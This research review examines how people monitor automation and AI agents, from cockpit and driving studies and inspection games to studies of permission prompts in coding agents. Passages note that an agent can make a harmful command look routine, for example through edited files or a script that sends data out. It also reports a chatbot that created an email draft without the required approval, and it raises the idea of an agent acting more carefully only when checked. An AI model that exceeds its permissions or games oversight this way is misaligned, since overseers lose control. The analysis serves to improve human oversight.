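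The paper interprets the equal division of attention as a sign that people trusted the system as a whole and distinguished little between its parts. If attention is scarce, as the effect of workload suggests, it should go first to the display that fails most often. So people probably looked too little at the least reliable display compared with the most reliable one. An average across the three displays would have hidden this misallocation. The equal division doesn't show whether people looked too little overall.

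*Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, by Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues, also reports that airline pilots in a full flight simulator spent less time looking at the primary flight parameters at higher levels of automation. They also flew better and had a lower workload. Pilots flying by hand need those readings to control the aircraft, whereas pilots supervising an autopilot need them only to notice that something is wrong. Even a pilot who monitors the right amount would therefore be expected to look at them less under automation, so the finding doesn't show that these pilots monitored too little.

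### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

An overseer who notices a failure still has to respond to it. Researchers describe automation by its degree, meaning how much of the work the machine takes over. The degree is low for a system that only gathers information, higher for one that recommends an action, and higher still for one that carries out the action.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better while the automation worked, but when it failed they performed worse and understood the situation less well. These problems were most likely when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

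Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, sums up the trade-off as "The higher the tree, the harder it falls". If this is right, making an agent more capable can raise the average quality of its work while also making its occasional failures worse.

The engineers Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that this applied outside simple laboratory tasks. In a reply to another researcher, they separately examined the meta-analysis results that came from complex work environments. They also questioned how the meta-analysis ranked outcomes. It ordered each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, then ranked their outcomes according to which differences were statistically significant. This kind of ranking records the direction of an effect but not its size, and a small experiment may show no significant difference only because it had too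 few participants.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) studied professional operators in simulated nuclear plant work and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect. The disagreement matters because most experiments use students who learn a task in an hour or so. Professional operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues to help when a machine fails, which could protect them from effects that are clear in a laboratory. But experiments with professionals are expensive and usually small, so failing to find an effect in one is weak evidence that there is none.

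Both sides have only indirect evidence about monitoring. People may recover poorly from a failure because they checked too little, but also because they were out of practice at the manual task or watched closely without understanding what the automation was doing. In the last two cases, more frequent checks of the same kind would not help much.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

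The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her, never identified her as a pedestrian, and didn't correctly predict her path. The employee had been watching her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave the probable cause as the employee's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone.

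A camera in the car filmed the operator, so there is direct evidence of where she was looking, which is missing from most accidents that investigators attribute to complacency. Watching the road was most of her job, so it took little time from other work, and failing to watch could lead to a death. It is hard to see how any reasonable weighing of the lost time against that risk could show that she monitored enough.

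The board also criticised Uber, which had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one and had no adequate way of countering operators' complacency. Uber seldom reviewed its video of operators to see whether they were following the rules, so the company was also monitoring too little. The board's criticism of Uber partly answers Moray and Inagaki's complaint about blaming the operator, though its statement of cause still put the operator first.

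Studies of ordinary drivers give a better idea of how common such behaviour is than one accident can. Most of these studies look at partial automation, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Morando and colleagues, in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), recorded drivers on public roads around the moments when they switched the automation off. While it was on, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did after taking over. They did not make up for this with longer looks at the road ahead.

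*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), describes mixed findings in earlier research. Some studies recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on, but others did not. Some also found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

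Drivers sometimes have good reason to change where they look when the car steers itself. Someone steering through a bend needs to look at the road just ahead to stay in lane. When the car steers, the driver can look further along the road for hazards, but a measure that counts only glances at the near road would record this as inattention. Looking at a phone has no such justification. Even so, to say how much looking away is too much, researchers would need to know how often the automation fails and how quickly the driver must then respond. A two-second glance at the dashboard may do no harm on a quiet motorway with a long view, but it may take up most of the time available to brake in a city street.

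## Do people ever check too much?

When an experiment scores people only on the failures they catch, extra checks never lower their score. To find people who check too much, researchers have to penalize each check. Sheridan and Rouse did this in their 1972 sampling experiment and found that people checked too much.

Research on people and AI often lacks such a price. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers (people paid to do small online jobs) made decisions with help from AI. In 41 of them, the researchers mentioned a base payment and no bonus. A worker on a flat fee is paid the same for right and wrong answers, and earns more per hour by finishing sooner. This pushes people towards checking too little, so these studies are poorly suited to showing whether people check too much. A bonus for accuracy helps, but researchers can't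 tell whether the extra checks were worth making unless the worker's time also has a price.

### An inspector and a worker

Game theorists use a model called the inspection game to study checks that use up resources. A worker can do a job properly or shirk, and an inspector decides whether to inspect without knowing which the worker chose. Suppose the worker gains 5 points by shirking but gets a 25-point penalty if caught. The inspector loses 5 points by inspecting and earns 10 for catching a shirker.

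The worker and the inspector both have to be unpredictable. If the worker always shirked, the inspector would always inspect, and the worker would do better to work. But once the worker always worked, the inspector would stop inspecting, and the worker would go back to shirking.

Let c be the probability that the inspector inspects and s the probability that the worker shirks. Shirking gains the worker 5 − 25c points on average. This is positive when c is below 20%, so the worker would always shirk, and negative when c is above 20%, so the worker never would. An inspection gains the inspector 10s − 5 points on average, which is positive only when s is above 50%. At c = 20% and s = 50%, neither player can gain by changing, and this pair of rates is the game's equilibrium. In general,

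c = gain from shirking / penalty, and s = cost of inspecting / reward for a catch.

Oddly, the inspector's cost doesn't affect how often they inspect. If an inspection cost 8 points instead of 5, the inspection rate would stay at 20%, but the worker would shirk 80% of the time instead of 50%.

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of this game for money. Instead of shirking, participants could steal from each other. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, and the computer formed new groups every round so that inspectors couldn't build a reputation with a particular thief. In the first experiment, the penalty was 6 points for 15 rounds, then 25 points for another 15. The second experiment reversed the order. In equilibrium, the smaller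 penalty raises the inspection rate to 5/6, or 83%, but leaves the theft rate at 50%.

The table gives the range of average rates in the middle half of the rounds. The last column is calculated from the theft rates and the prices.

| Penalty | Equilibrium inspection rate | Actual inspection rate | Actual theft rate | Most profitable inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points (first experiment) | 83% | 48–56% | 54–66% | 100% |
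| 6 points (second experiment) | 83% | 54–64% | 64–72% | 100% |
| 25 points (first experiment) | 20% | 31–40% | 33–46% | 0% |
| 25 points (second experiment) | 20% | 42–56% | 44–52% | Makes little difference |

Participants inspected more often than the equilibrium rate when the penalty was large and less often when it was small. But the equilibrium is a good guide for an inspector only if the potential thieves follow it too, and in this case they didn't. An inspection was worth its cost whenever the chance of theft was above 50%. By that standard, the inspectors in the first experiment checked too little in the first half and too much in the second.

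Participants lost fewer points by checking too much than by checking too little. At a theft rate of 40%, an unnecessary inspection lost 1 point on average, and participants made one about a third of the time, so they lost roughly 0.35 points per round. With the small penalty, they lost roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points per round by skipping inspections that were worth making.

To explain these results, Rauhut and Junker simulated players who mix a sensible decision rule with random noise. The simulation resembled the human data when noise made up about half of each decision. Such noise pulls every rate towards 50%, so people who should rarely inspect will inspect too often, and people who should nearly always inspect will do it too rarely, even if they neither like nor dislike checking. If overseers of agents are similarly erratic, those with very reliable agents will tend to over-monitor, because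 random mistakes can only raise a rate that should be zero.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) examined whether inspectors respond to their own costs and rewards. In an experiment with 200 people, stronger incentives to inspect led to less theft, as the theory predicts, but also to more inspections. People seem to check more when checking pays them better, even though perfectly strategic players in equilibrium would not.

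### When the worker is a machine

An autopilot flies the same way whether or not its pilot is watching. If inspections don't change an agent's error rate, the overseer doesn't need to consider how the agent will respond to them, only whether an inspection gains more than it loses. With the payoffs above, each inspection of an agent that errs in 2% of its jobs loses 4.8 points on average, so the best inspection rate is zero. Inspecting 20% of the jobs, which is right for the human worker, would be over-monitoring.

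Inspecting people also does some good even when it finds nothing, because workers who know that an inspector may come have a reason not to shirk. Most machines don't respond to the possibility of inspection. Managers who value spot checks for their effect on workers may keep making them when software does the work, without this benefit. Such checks can still find errors and show how often the agent makes them. An LLM agent that worked more carefully when it detected a check would respond to inspection partly as a human worker does.

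Rauhut found that people respond to their own incentives, which suits overseeing a machine better than it suits playing the game. Someone overseeing a machine should check more when checking is easy or errors do a lot of harm.

### Learning from experience whether checking pays

Outside the laboratory, overseers have to work out for themselves whether checking is worthwhile. In *Click or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016) studied how people learn this. In each of three experiments, 48 people made 100 choices between a button labelled "Check" and one labelled "Continue". Nobody told them what a check cost or what it could prevent, but after each choice they saw how many points each button would have paid. A point was worth about half a US cent.

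The researchers modelled the payoffs on three everyday situations, though participants saw only buttons and points.

| Situation | Payoff from continuing | Payoff from checking | Better on average | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short contract that may hide a charge | +2, but −11 in 10% of trials | +1, but −1 in 10% of trials | Checking (0.8 against 0.7) | 41% |
| A text message that arrives while driving | 0 | +1, but −10 in 10% of trials | Continuing (0 against −0.1) | 64% |
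| An attractive offer that may disappear | +1, but +11 in 10% of trials | +2, but +1 in 10% of trials | Continuing (2.0 against 1.9) | 64% |

People checked too little with the contract, where checking was better on average but worse in nine trials out of ten. They checked too much in the other two situations, where checking was worse on average but better in nine trials out of ten. They seem to have favoured the button that usually gave the better result and given too little weight to the rare trials that mattered most.

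More than 70% of participants checked on the first trial in each of the three experiments, perhaps because the word "Check" sounded prudent. With the contract, the rate fell to 54% on the second trial and 23% on the third. In the two situations where checking usually gave the better result, the rate stayed high.

Roth and colleagues explain this with a model in which people rely on a small sample of their past experiences. A later paper, *Impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, uses a simple version in which people base each decision on five randomly drawn earlier trials. If a rare event happens in 10% of trials, 59% of these samples won't include it, so people who decide this way will usually act as though it never happens.

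The experiments rule out some other explanations. Both buttons required the same number of clicks, so people couldn't save effort by skipping a check. Checking also didn't involve reading a dull contract or opening an interesting message, so boredom and curiosity can't explain the results either.

But the stakes were tiny. Someone who pressed the worse button every time would have lost only about 5 cents on average, because the difference was just 0.1 points per trial. A hundred trials were also too few to show which button was better. If the trials were independent, each participant had about a 45% chance of getting nine or fewer rare events, in which case the button with the worse long-run average would have earned more over the session. Many participants who seemed to be making a mistake were therefore right about their own session. Still, indifferent people would have checked about half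 the time in every experiment, whereas these participants favored the worse button in all three, which supports the explanation.

A fourth experiment tested two ways of encouraging people to check. For a fee, the 40 participants could check whether a gamble would win 10 points or lose 1. Checking was the best policy on average, but in any single trial a lucky guess would have earned more because it avoided the fee. Participants checked only 18% of the time. Cutting the fee by 80% raised the rate to 27%. Keeping the original fee but adding a bonus of 0.4 points per check raised it to 60%, although the two changes were worth the same on average. Checking was the most profitable choice in three-quarters of trials with the bonus, but in none with the lower fee.

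This result also suggests how people might come to check too much, since a small, reliable reward for each check can encourage checking whether or not it is useful. Roth and colleagues see this in an earlier experiment by Zwick and colleagues (2003), in which people looking for an apartment viewed too many when each search was expensive. One more search usually brought a gain but occasionally a large loss.

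When someone oversees a reliable agent, most checks find nothing, as with the contract, so they should learn from experience to check too little. They may check too much if each check is slightly reassuring and the harm it does is rare or hard to notice. For example, a user might keep opening a window to see how an agent is getting on, find this mildly satisfying, and never connect it with a later mistake in the work it interrupted. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments involved neither agents nor interruptions.

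### Giving up on a machine after it makes a mistake

Distrust may also lead people to check too much. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and had therefore seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

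*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports a similar result with an automated aid that helped people look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Participants trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might make errors raised their trust again, even when the aid didn't deserve it, so the explanation didn't make them better judges of the aid.

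Later studies support a narrower claim than a general dislike of algorithms. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, failed to replicate the finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. But after bad advice, their participants cut their use of the automated adviser more than their use of the human one. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These results are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and then react harshly to their errors.

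Researchers call it disuse when people neglect or reject automation that would have helped them. Disuse differs from over-monitoring, although both can come from distrust. A forecaster who drops a helpful model has no output to check, but has more work to do and may make more errors. Over-monitoring wastes time on checks that weren't worth making. A person can also move from disuse to over-monitoring, by coming to trust a rejected agent enough to try it again but then checking every line it writes.

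Participants in the algorithm aversion studies chose between the model's forecasts and their own, and couldn't use the model and check it. The studies therefore can't show whether distrustful people would have checked too much. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues let some people adjust the model's forecasts, and these people were more willing to use it, even when they could make only small changes. Some people who seem to refuse a model may therefore want a little control over it. But people with that control may change forecasts that were better left alone, just as an overseer may block a safe command or change an accurate label.

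Still, somebody who overestimates an agent's error rate after a visible mistake will probably check it too much. But that depends on whether the mistake was unrepresentative. If an agent has done only three jobs and got one wrong, more checking is sensible. It becomes excessive only if the overseer keeps it up while evidence accumulates that the agent is reliable.

### The two kinds of harm from false alarms

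Some agents warn their overseers about possible problems. Researchers call acting on a warning "compliance" and leaving the system alone when there is no warning "reliance". One might expect false alarms to reduce compliance, because people stop believing the warnings, and missed problems to reduce reliance, because people stop assuming that no warning means no problem.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who did a tracking task while an automated aid monitored a system for failures. An aid that tended to miss failures seemed to affect only reliance. An aid that tended to raise false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it hurt overall performance more.

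The loss of reliance could plausibly lead to over-monitoring. Suppose an aid raises many false alarms but rarely misses a failure. Its silence is then strong evidence that all is well, even though its warnings are weak evidence of trouble. An overseer who tires of the false alarms and starts checking during the silences is looking when they are least likely to find a problem. The same overseer may also respond slowly to true warnings, and so check both too much and too little within the same hour, which a total count of checks would not reveal.

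The effect may be weaker among professionals. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half of the alerts were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or respond to them more slowly. Controllers already watch the traffic closely, so they can quickly judge whether an alert is real. The user of an LLM agent may have to open several files to do the same.

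### Does checking LLM output waste effort?

Studies of LLM tools have more often measured how demanding the work is than whether the checks were worthwhile. Fan, Liu and colleagues gave 60 people three programming tasks (*When Help Hurts*, 2026). They compared working without AI to using the same language model through suggestions inside the code, a chat window or structured prompting.

With AI, people had a lower immediate workload, finished faster and produced more correct code. But stress and fatigue grew from task to task, and part of that growth was associated with what Fan and colleagues call verification load. They calculate this from the number of failures, the time before the code first compiles, how much people rewrite, and how often they pause or switch between activities.

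A high verification load doesn't mean that someone checked too much. A pause may be a check, a moment of thought, or a sign of tiredness. Repeated failures may even come from checking too little before running the code. The index shows that some of the effort AI saves comes back as other work, but it doesn't separate useful work from waste. Since the AI improved speed and correctness in these tasks, the extra work may have been worthwhile, at least for a single session.

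In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) measured mental effort more directly. Twenty computer science students read six pieces of code, three with access to a chatbot, and then answered questions about each piece without the chatbot. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower responses indicate that the main task is taking more of a person's attention.

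Students' responses were 11.2% slower when they had the chatbot, even excluding periods when they were typing. Responses were still 6.9% slower during the questions that followed, when the chatbot was no longer available. But the students did not rate the work as more demanding, and there was no evidence that they understood the code better.

Two features of the experiment weaken the case for over-monitoring, even though using the chatbot took more effort for the same result. Scores were close to the maximum with and without the chatbot, so it could not have raised them much. The effort also included writing questions and reading replies, not just checking. Some students reported skimming the code, or reading the chatbot's explanation instead, which would mean they checked less. Still, the gap between measured and reported effort matters for overseers, because people who don't notice how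 much effort checking takes have little reason to cut back when it stops being worthwhile.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) comes closer to measuring wasted checks, because it compares how often people verified an LLM's correct and incorrect answers. In one condition, people saw the model's uncertainty alongside its output and reported searching the internet for about 40% of the correct answers and 51% of the incorrect ones. In the baseline condition, verification did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers.

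A check on a correct answer is unnecessary in hindsight, but it was a mistake only if the person could have known that the answer was probably correct, or if an error would have mattered too little to justify the search. If people in the baseline condition had no way to tell good answers from bad, checking both equally often was the best they could do. The comparison measures how well people target their checks. To show that people checked too much, the researchers would also have needed to weigh the effort of each search against the harm of each wrong answer.

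Developers may also complain about having to check so much partly because the mix of their work has changed. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which questioned developers at two points in time, found that the balance of their work had shifted from creating code towards verifying it, but found no increase in reviewing code. If writing code takes less time and reviewing takes as long as before, reviewing becomes a larger share of the work, which may be unpleasant but isn't evidence that developers check too much.

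### When is excessive checking most likely?

Blame can make checking worthwhile for the overseer even when it isn't worthwhile for the organisation. An engineer in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that AI had made the job harder because, being accountable for the result, they had to look through it "line by line". If a missed error would damage this engineer's reputation and nobody minds how long the review takes, it is sensible for the engineer to read every line, though this may be more checking than is worthwhile for the employer.

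Fixed habits can also lead people to check too much. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify an LLM's answers, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. Anyone who really verifies everything is probably checking too much on trivial questions, though people may check less than they say. One of the selective participants was more likely to verify an answer when an error would have a greater impact, when they were less able to judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed less logical. This approach is close to the cost rule because it considers both how harmful an error would be and how likely one is.

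People find it harder to adjust their checking when they don't know how reliable a tool is. When *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) asked users about messages that remind them to check, one wanted to know how often AI is wrong, and another said that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". A general reminder is the same whether a tool errs once in ten answers or once in a thousand. Users who always follow it will check the second tool too much unless its rare errors are very harmful.

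A sensible level of checking can become excessive when the agent improves. An overseer who learned to check every output from an unreliable agent may keep doing so after the vendor replaces it with a better one. It takes many clean audits to establish that the error rate is low, so the overseer can reasonably keep checking at the old level for a while, but not indefinitely.

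## Do people read the permission prompts that agents show?

Anthropic says permission prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A prompt can stop a harmful action only if the developer reads it and can work out what the action will do.

### What a prompt shows

A typical prompt in Claude Code has a title, a short description such as "Run the test suite", and the command, in this case "npm test". According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can answer yes or no, switch to automatic screening, or answer yes and stop prompts for similar commands. Claude Code saves this last answer as a rule and applies it in later sessions on the same project.

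The text of a command often doesn't reveal what the command will do. For example, "npm test" runs whatever script the project's settings name "test". scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* points out that an agent can edit a project's files and then ask to run them through a harmless-looking command. To be sure the command is safe, the user would have to read every file the agent has changed.

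*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and attributed 105 of them partly to the way users reviewed the agent's actions. In 80 cases the user had turned on auto-approve, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action (a few cases involved both). One such prompt showed only "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code is in the file setup.py. The sample contains only cases where something went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often uninformative prompts lead to damage.

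A user who knows what a command does may still not know whether it is the right one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared cluster of computers, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it. The command was valid, but the job could have belonged to somebody else. To catch this error, the user has to compare the job's name with the one they had in mind.

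More informative forms of approval exist, such as previews of file changes and plans for the whole job. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

Even a user who reads every prompt may not review every action, because agents do some things without asking. Claude Code, for example, doesn't ask before running many commands that only read files. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission*, including the Claude chatbot. They had set a tool to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their request.

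### One dangerous command among routine ones

In Anthropic's study, only 13.6% of the 1,053 testers refused the dangerous command. They were working on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, where approving the command did no damage. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session, compared with about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic screener blocked 89% of the same commands.

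There were enough testers that chance can't explain the low catch rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. How well the result applies to developers at work is less clear.

The testers were working in a disposable environment, where a command that would alarm a developer on their own project may have seemed harmless. A tester who wanted to finish the task had little reason to stop and examine it. Approving without reading may even have been sensible for them, given the time that checking takes and how little harm a mistake could do. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, in which case the catch rate in ordinary use would be even lower than the one measured.

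The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. If that prompt appeared after a similar length of time in each session, the testers who clicked fastest would have answered the most prompts before it. Their low catch rate might then be due to haste from the start rather than fading attention. Researchers would need to randomly assign the position of the dangerous prompt, or show each person several dangerous prompts, to tell these explanations apart.

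Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were between five and six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. By then, most of their few refusals of dangerous commands could have had little to do with the danger.

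Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in its announcement that automatic screening would replace prompts as the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, and it describes the participants as "professional testers", while Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers", so it is hard to tell how much they knew about the commands. But even if the true catch rate were three times the measured rate, people would still approve about 59% of clearly dangerous commands.

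### When people expect danger

The testers may have missed the commands because they didn't read them, or because they read them and saw nothing wrong. A browser game helps separate these explanations, because its players knew that some commands were dangerous. Players had 60 seconds to approve or deny as many of a coding agent's commands as they could, and they lost points for approving threats and for blocking harmless commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

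The average player missed a third of the threats. The table shows how much this varied and lists three harmless commands that players often blocked.

| Command | What it does | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | For example, deletes everything on the computer | 11.7% approved |
| Commands that reach outside the project | For example, displays the user's cloud passwords | 35.0% approved |
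| "npm run analyze" | Runs a script that sends data to an outside server | 64.7% approved |
| "kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)" | Stops a program to free a network port | 43% blocked |
| "rm -rf dist/" | Clears old build files | 45% blocked |
| "npm config set registry https://npm.internal" | Selects a company's internal source of software packages | 59% blocked |

Players blocked about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous. The players may have been more knowledgeable, since the game drew attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. But the gap is so large that most of the testers could probably have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it, so inattention was probably a bigger problem than lack of knowledge.

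Looking for danger helped less with "npm run analyze". Almost two-thirds of players approved the command, even though the harmful script was visible in the agent's log just above the prompt. Across three such commands, players missed 52.5% of the threats, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran malicious code. Some players may not have looked at the log, and others may have looked but not understood it.

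Players also made the opposite error by blocking harmless commands, such as "rm -rf dist/". "rm -rf" deletes files without asking for confirmation, so it looks alarming, but "dist/" normally contains files that the agent can build again. Players who blocked this command may have reacted to "rm -rf". Players blocked the three examples in the table unusually often, so these don't give an average false-block rate, but they show that some of the players' success against threats came from refusing too much. About 35% of players caught every threat, and only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands. 7% approved everything.

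One command, "cat ~/.zshrc", had no right answer because it displays a settings file in which some developers keep passwords and others keep nothing sensitive. Players split almost evenly, with 45.9% approving it. On their own computers, they would have known what the file contained, so the game makes some judgements harder than they are at work.

In other ways it makes them easier. About a third of its commands were threats, far more than in real use, so players had good reason to be suspicious. The time limit is also unrealistic, since a developer at work can take a minute over a puzzling command.

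A slower experiment used plain descriptions instead of commands. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and purchases. In one condition, 34 participants approved or denied each of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

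These participants blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved, perhaps because they would have welcomed it. Without that call, they blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions. People can evidently tell many good actions from bad ones when a prompt describes them in ordinary language. But nothing real was at stake in this experiment, and participants had more reason than usual to be suspicious because 39% of the actions were unrequested.

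If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, however, an overseer who performed as well as Yan's participants would block about 100 harmless actions for each harmful one they stopped. After a few dozen false blocks, a real overseer would probably become less suspicious and block fewer actions, including harmful ones.

Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each prompt. If approving a prompt unread takes 2 seconds, reading it adds 6 seconds. Reading catches about 60% of harmful actions. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, reading every prompt is worthwhile only if a missed harmful action wastes more than about 2.8 hours. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the threshold is about 28 hours. Mistakenly blocking safe actions would raise both figures. A developer whose work is backed up, and whose agent has no access to anything valuable, might be right to leave most prompts unread. That would be hard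 to defend on a system where one command could delete a company's customer records.

### What users do on their own projects

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic regards as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. Anthropic had reported a rate of 93% in March 2026, so refusals fell from about 7% to 3% in a few months. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

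Users are much more likely to reject plans than commands, turning down 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that they don't approve everything the agent proposes, but it is weaker evidence that they read plans and ignore commands. Plans involve taste and priorities, so a user may reject a good one to add a detail or choose another approach. A permission prompt usually concerns one small step in a job the user has already requested, so there is less to object to. A fair comparison would require knowing how many plans and how many commands deserved rejection.

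Many users avoid prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a shell command. About half of active command-line users have also written their own rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, so the agent can do almost anything without asking.

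Switching prompts off can be reasonable. Anthropic's documentation recommends doing so only in an isolated environment, where the agent can't damage anything outside that environment. Some of the sessions without prompts presumably follow this advice, and in those a prompt for every command would waste time. Anthropic's figures don't include a count of these sessions.

Many users say they pay little attention to permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default.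 A third said they had become less careful over time.

The survey suggests more care than the tester study does. People may overestimate how carefully they read, and those who volunteer for a survey about permissions may be more interested in them than most. The respondents' answers also suggest that they read selectively. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Only 32% said they checked which file a request named.

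Selective reading is a sensible way to save time, and even a careful user who did it would have a high approval rate. But it only catches risky commands that look risky, so it fails with commands like "npm run analyze", which look routine, and with harmful actions that seem to fit the task. It also depends on having the time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

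Users who refuse a prompt often want the agent to find an alternative, but they may still need to check what it does instead. Another interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when it stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach complied with the earlier refusals.

### Less care, or a move to watching?

Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more sessions but also interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving actions to watching the agent. These users may instead have grown tired of prompts and now notice only obvious problems.

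The increase in interruptions, from about 5% to 9% of turns, is weaker support for Anthropic's reading than it seems, because it doesn't count refused prompts. Suppose a new user gets three prompts per turn and refuses each with a probability of 3%. They will refuse something in about 9% of turns, in addition to interrupting 5% of them. A user on full auto-approve who interrupts 9% of turns would therefore step in less often overall. The number of prompts per turn is a guess, but the example shows that interruptions can rise while total interventions fall.

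The figures also compare different people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had run about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually confident from the start, so their habits may not show how a typical user changes with experience. Anthropic says two other things could also explain the difference. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users may approve each action only because that was the default.

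Still, some users do seem to switch to watching. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents during a run, and 40% said they let agents run with little monitoring. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must do both. Their choice seems to depend partly on the task, since 70% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. The same developer might ignore an agent that is writing tests but follow every step when it changes a payment system, and an average across all of that developer's sessions would not show the difference.

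Intervening less can also be a reasonable response to a better agent. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent needed less correction, intervening less was right by the cost standard. But these figures also omit errors that nobody noticed.

How well watching can replace approval depends on how quickly an action does harm and whether the user can undo it. If an agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program, the user can stop it after a minute and lose little. But interrupting an agent can't undo an email it has already sent, so the prompt is the user's last chance to prevent harm from irreversible actions. Such actions seem to be rare. When Anthropic had its model classify nearly a million individual actions by agents built on its public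 interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A user who watches may be able to repair most of the harm from the rest, provided they notice it.

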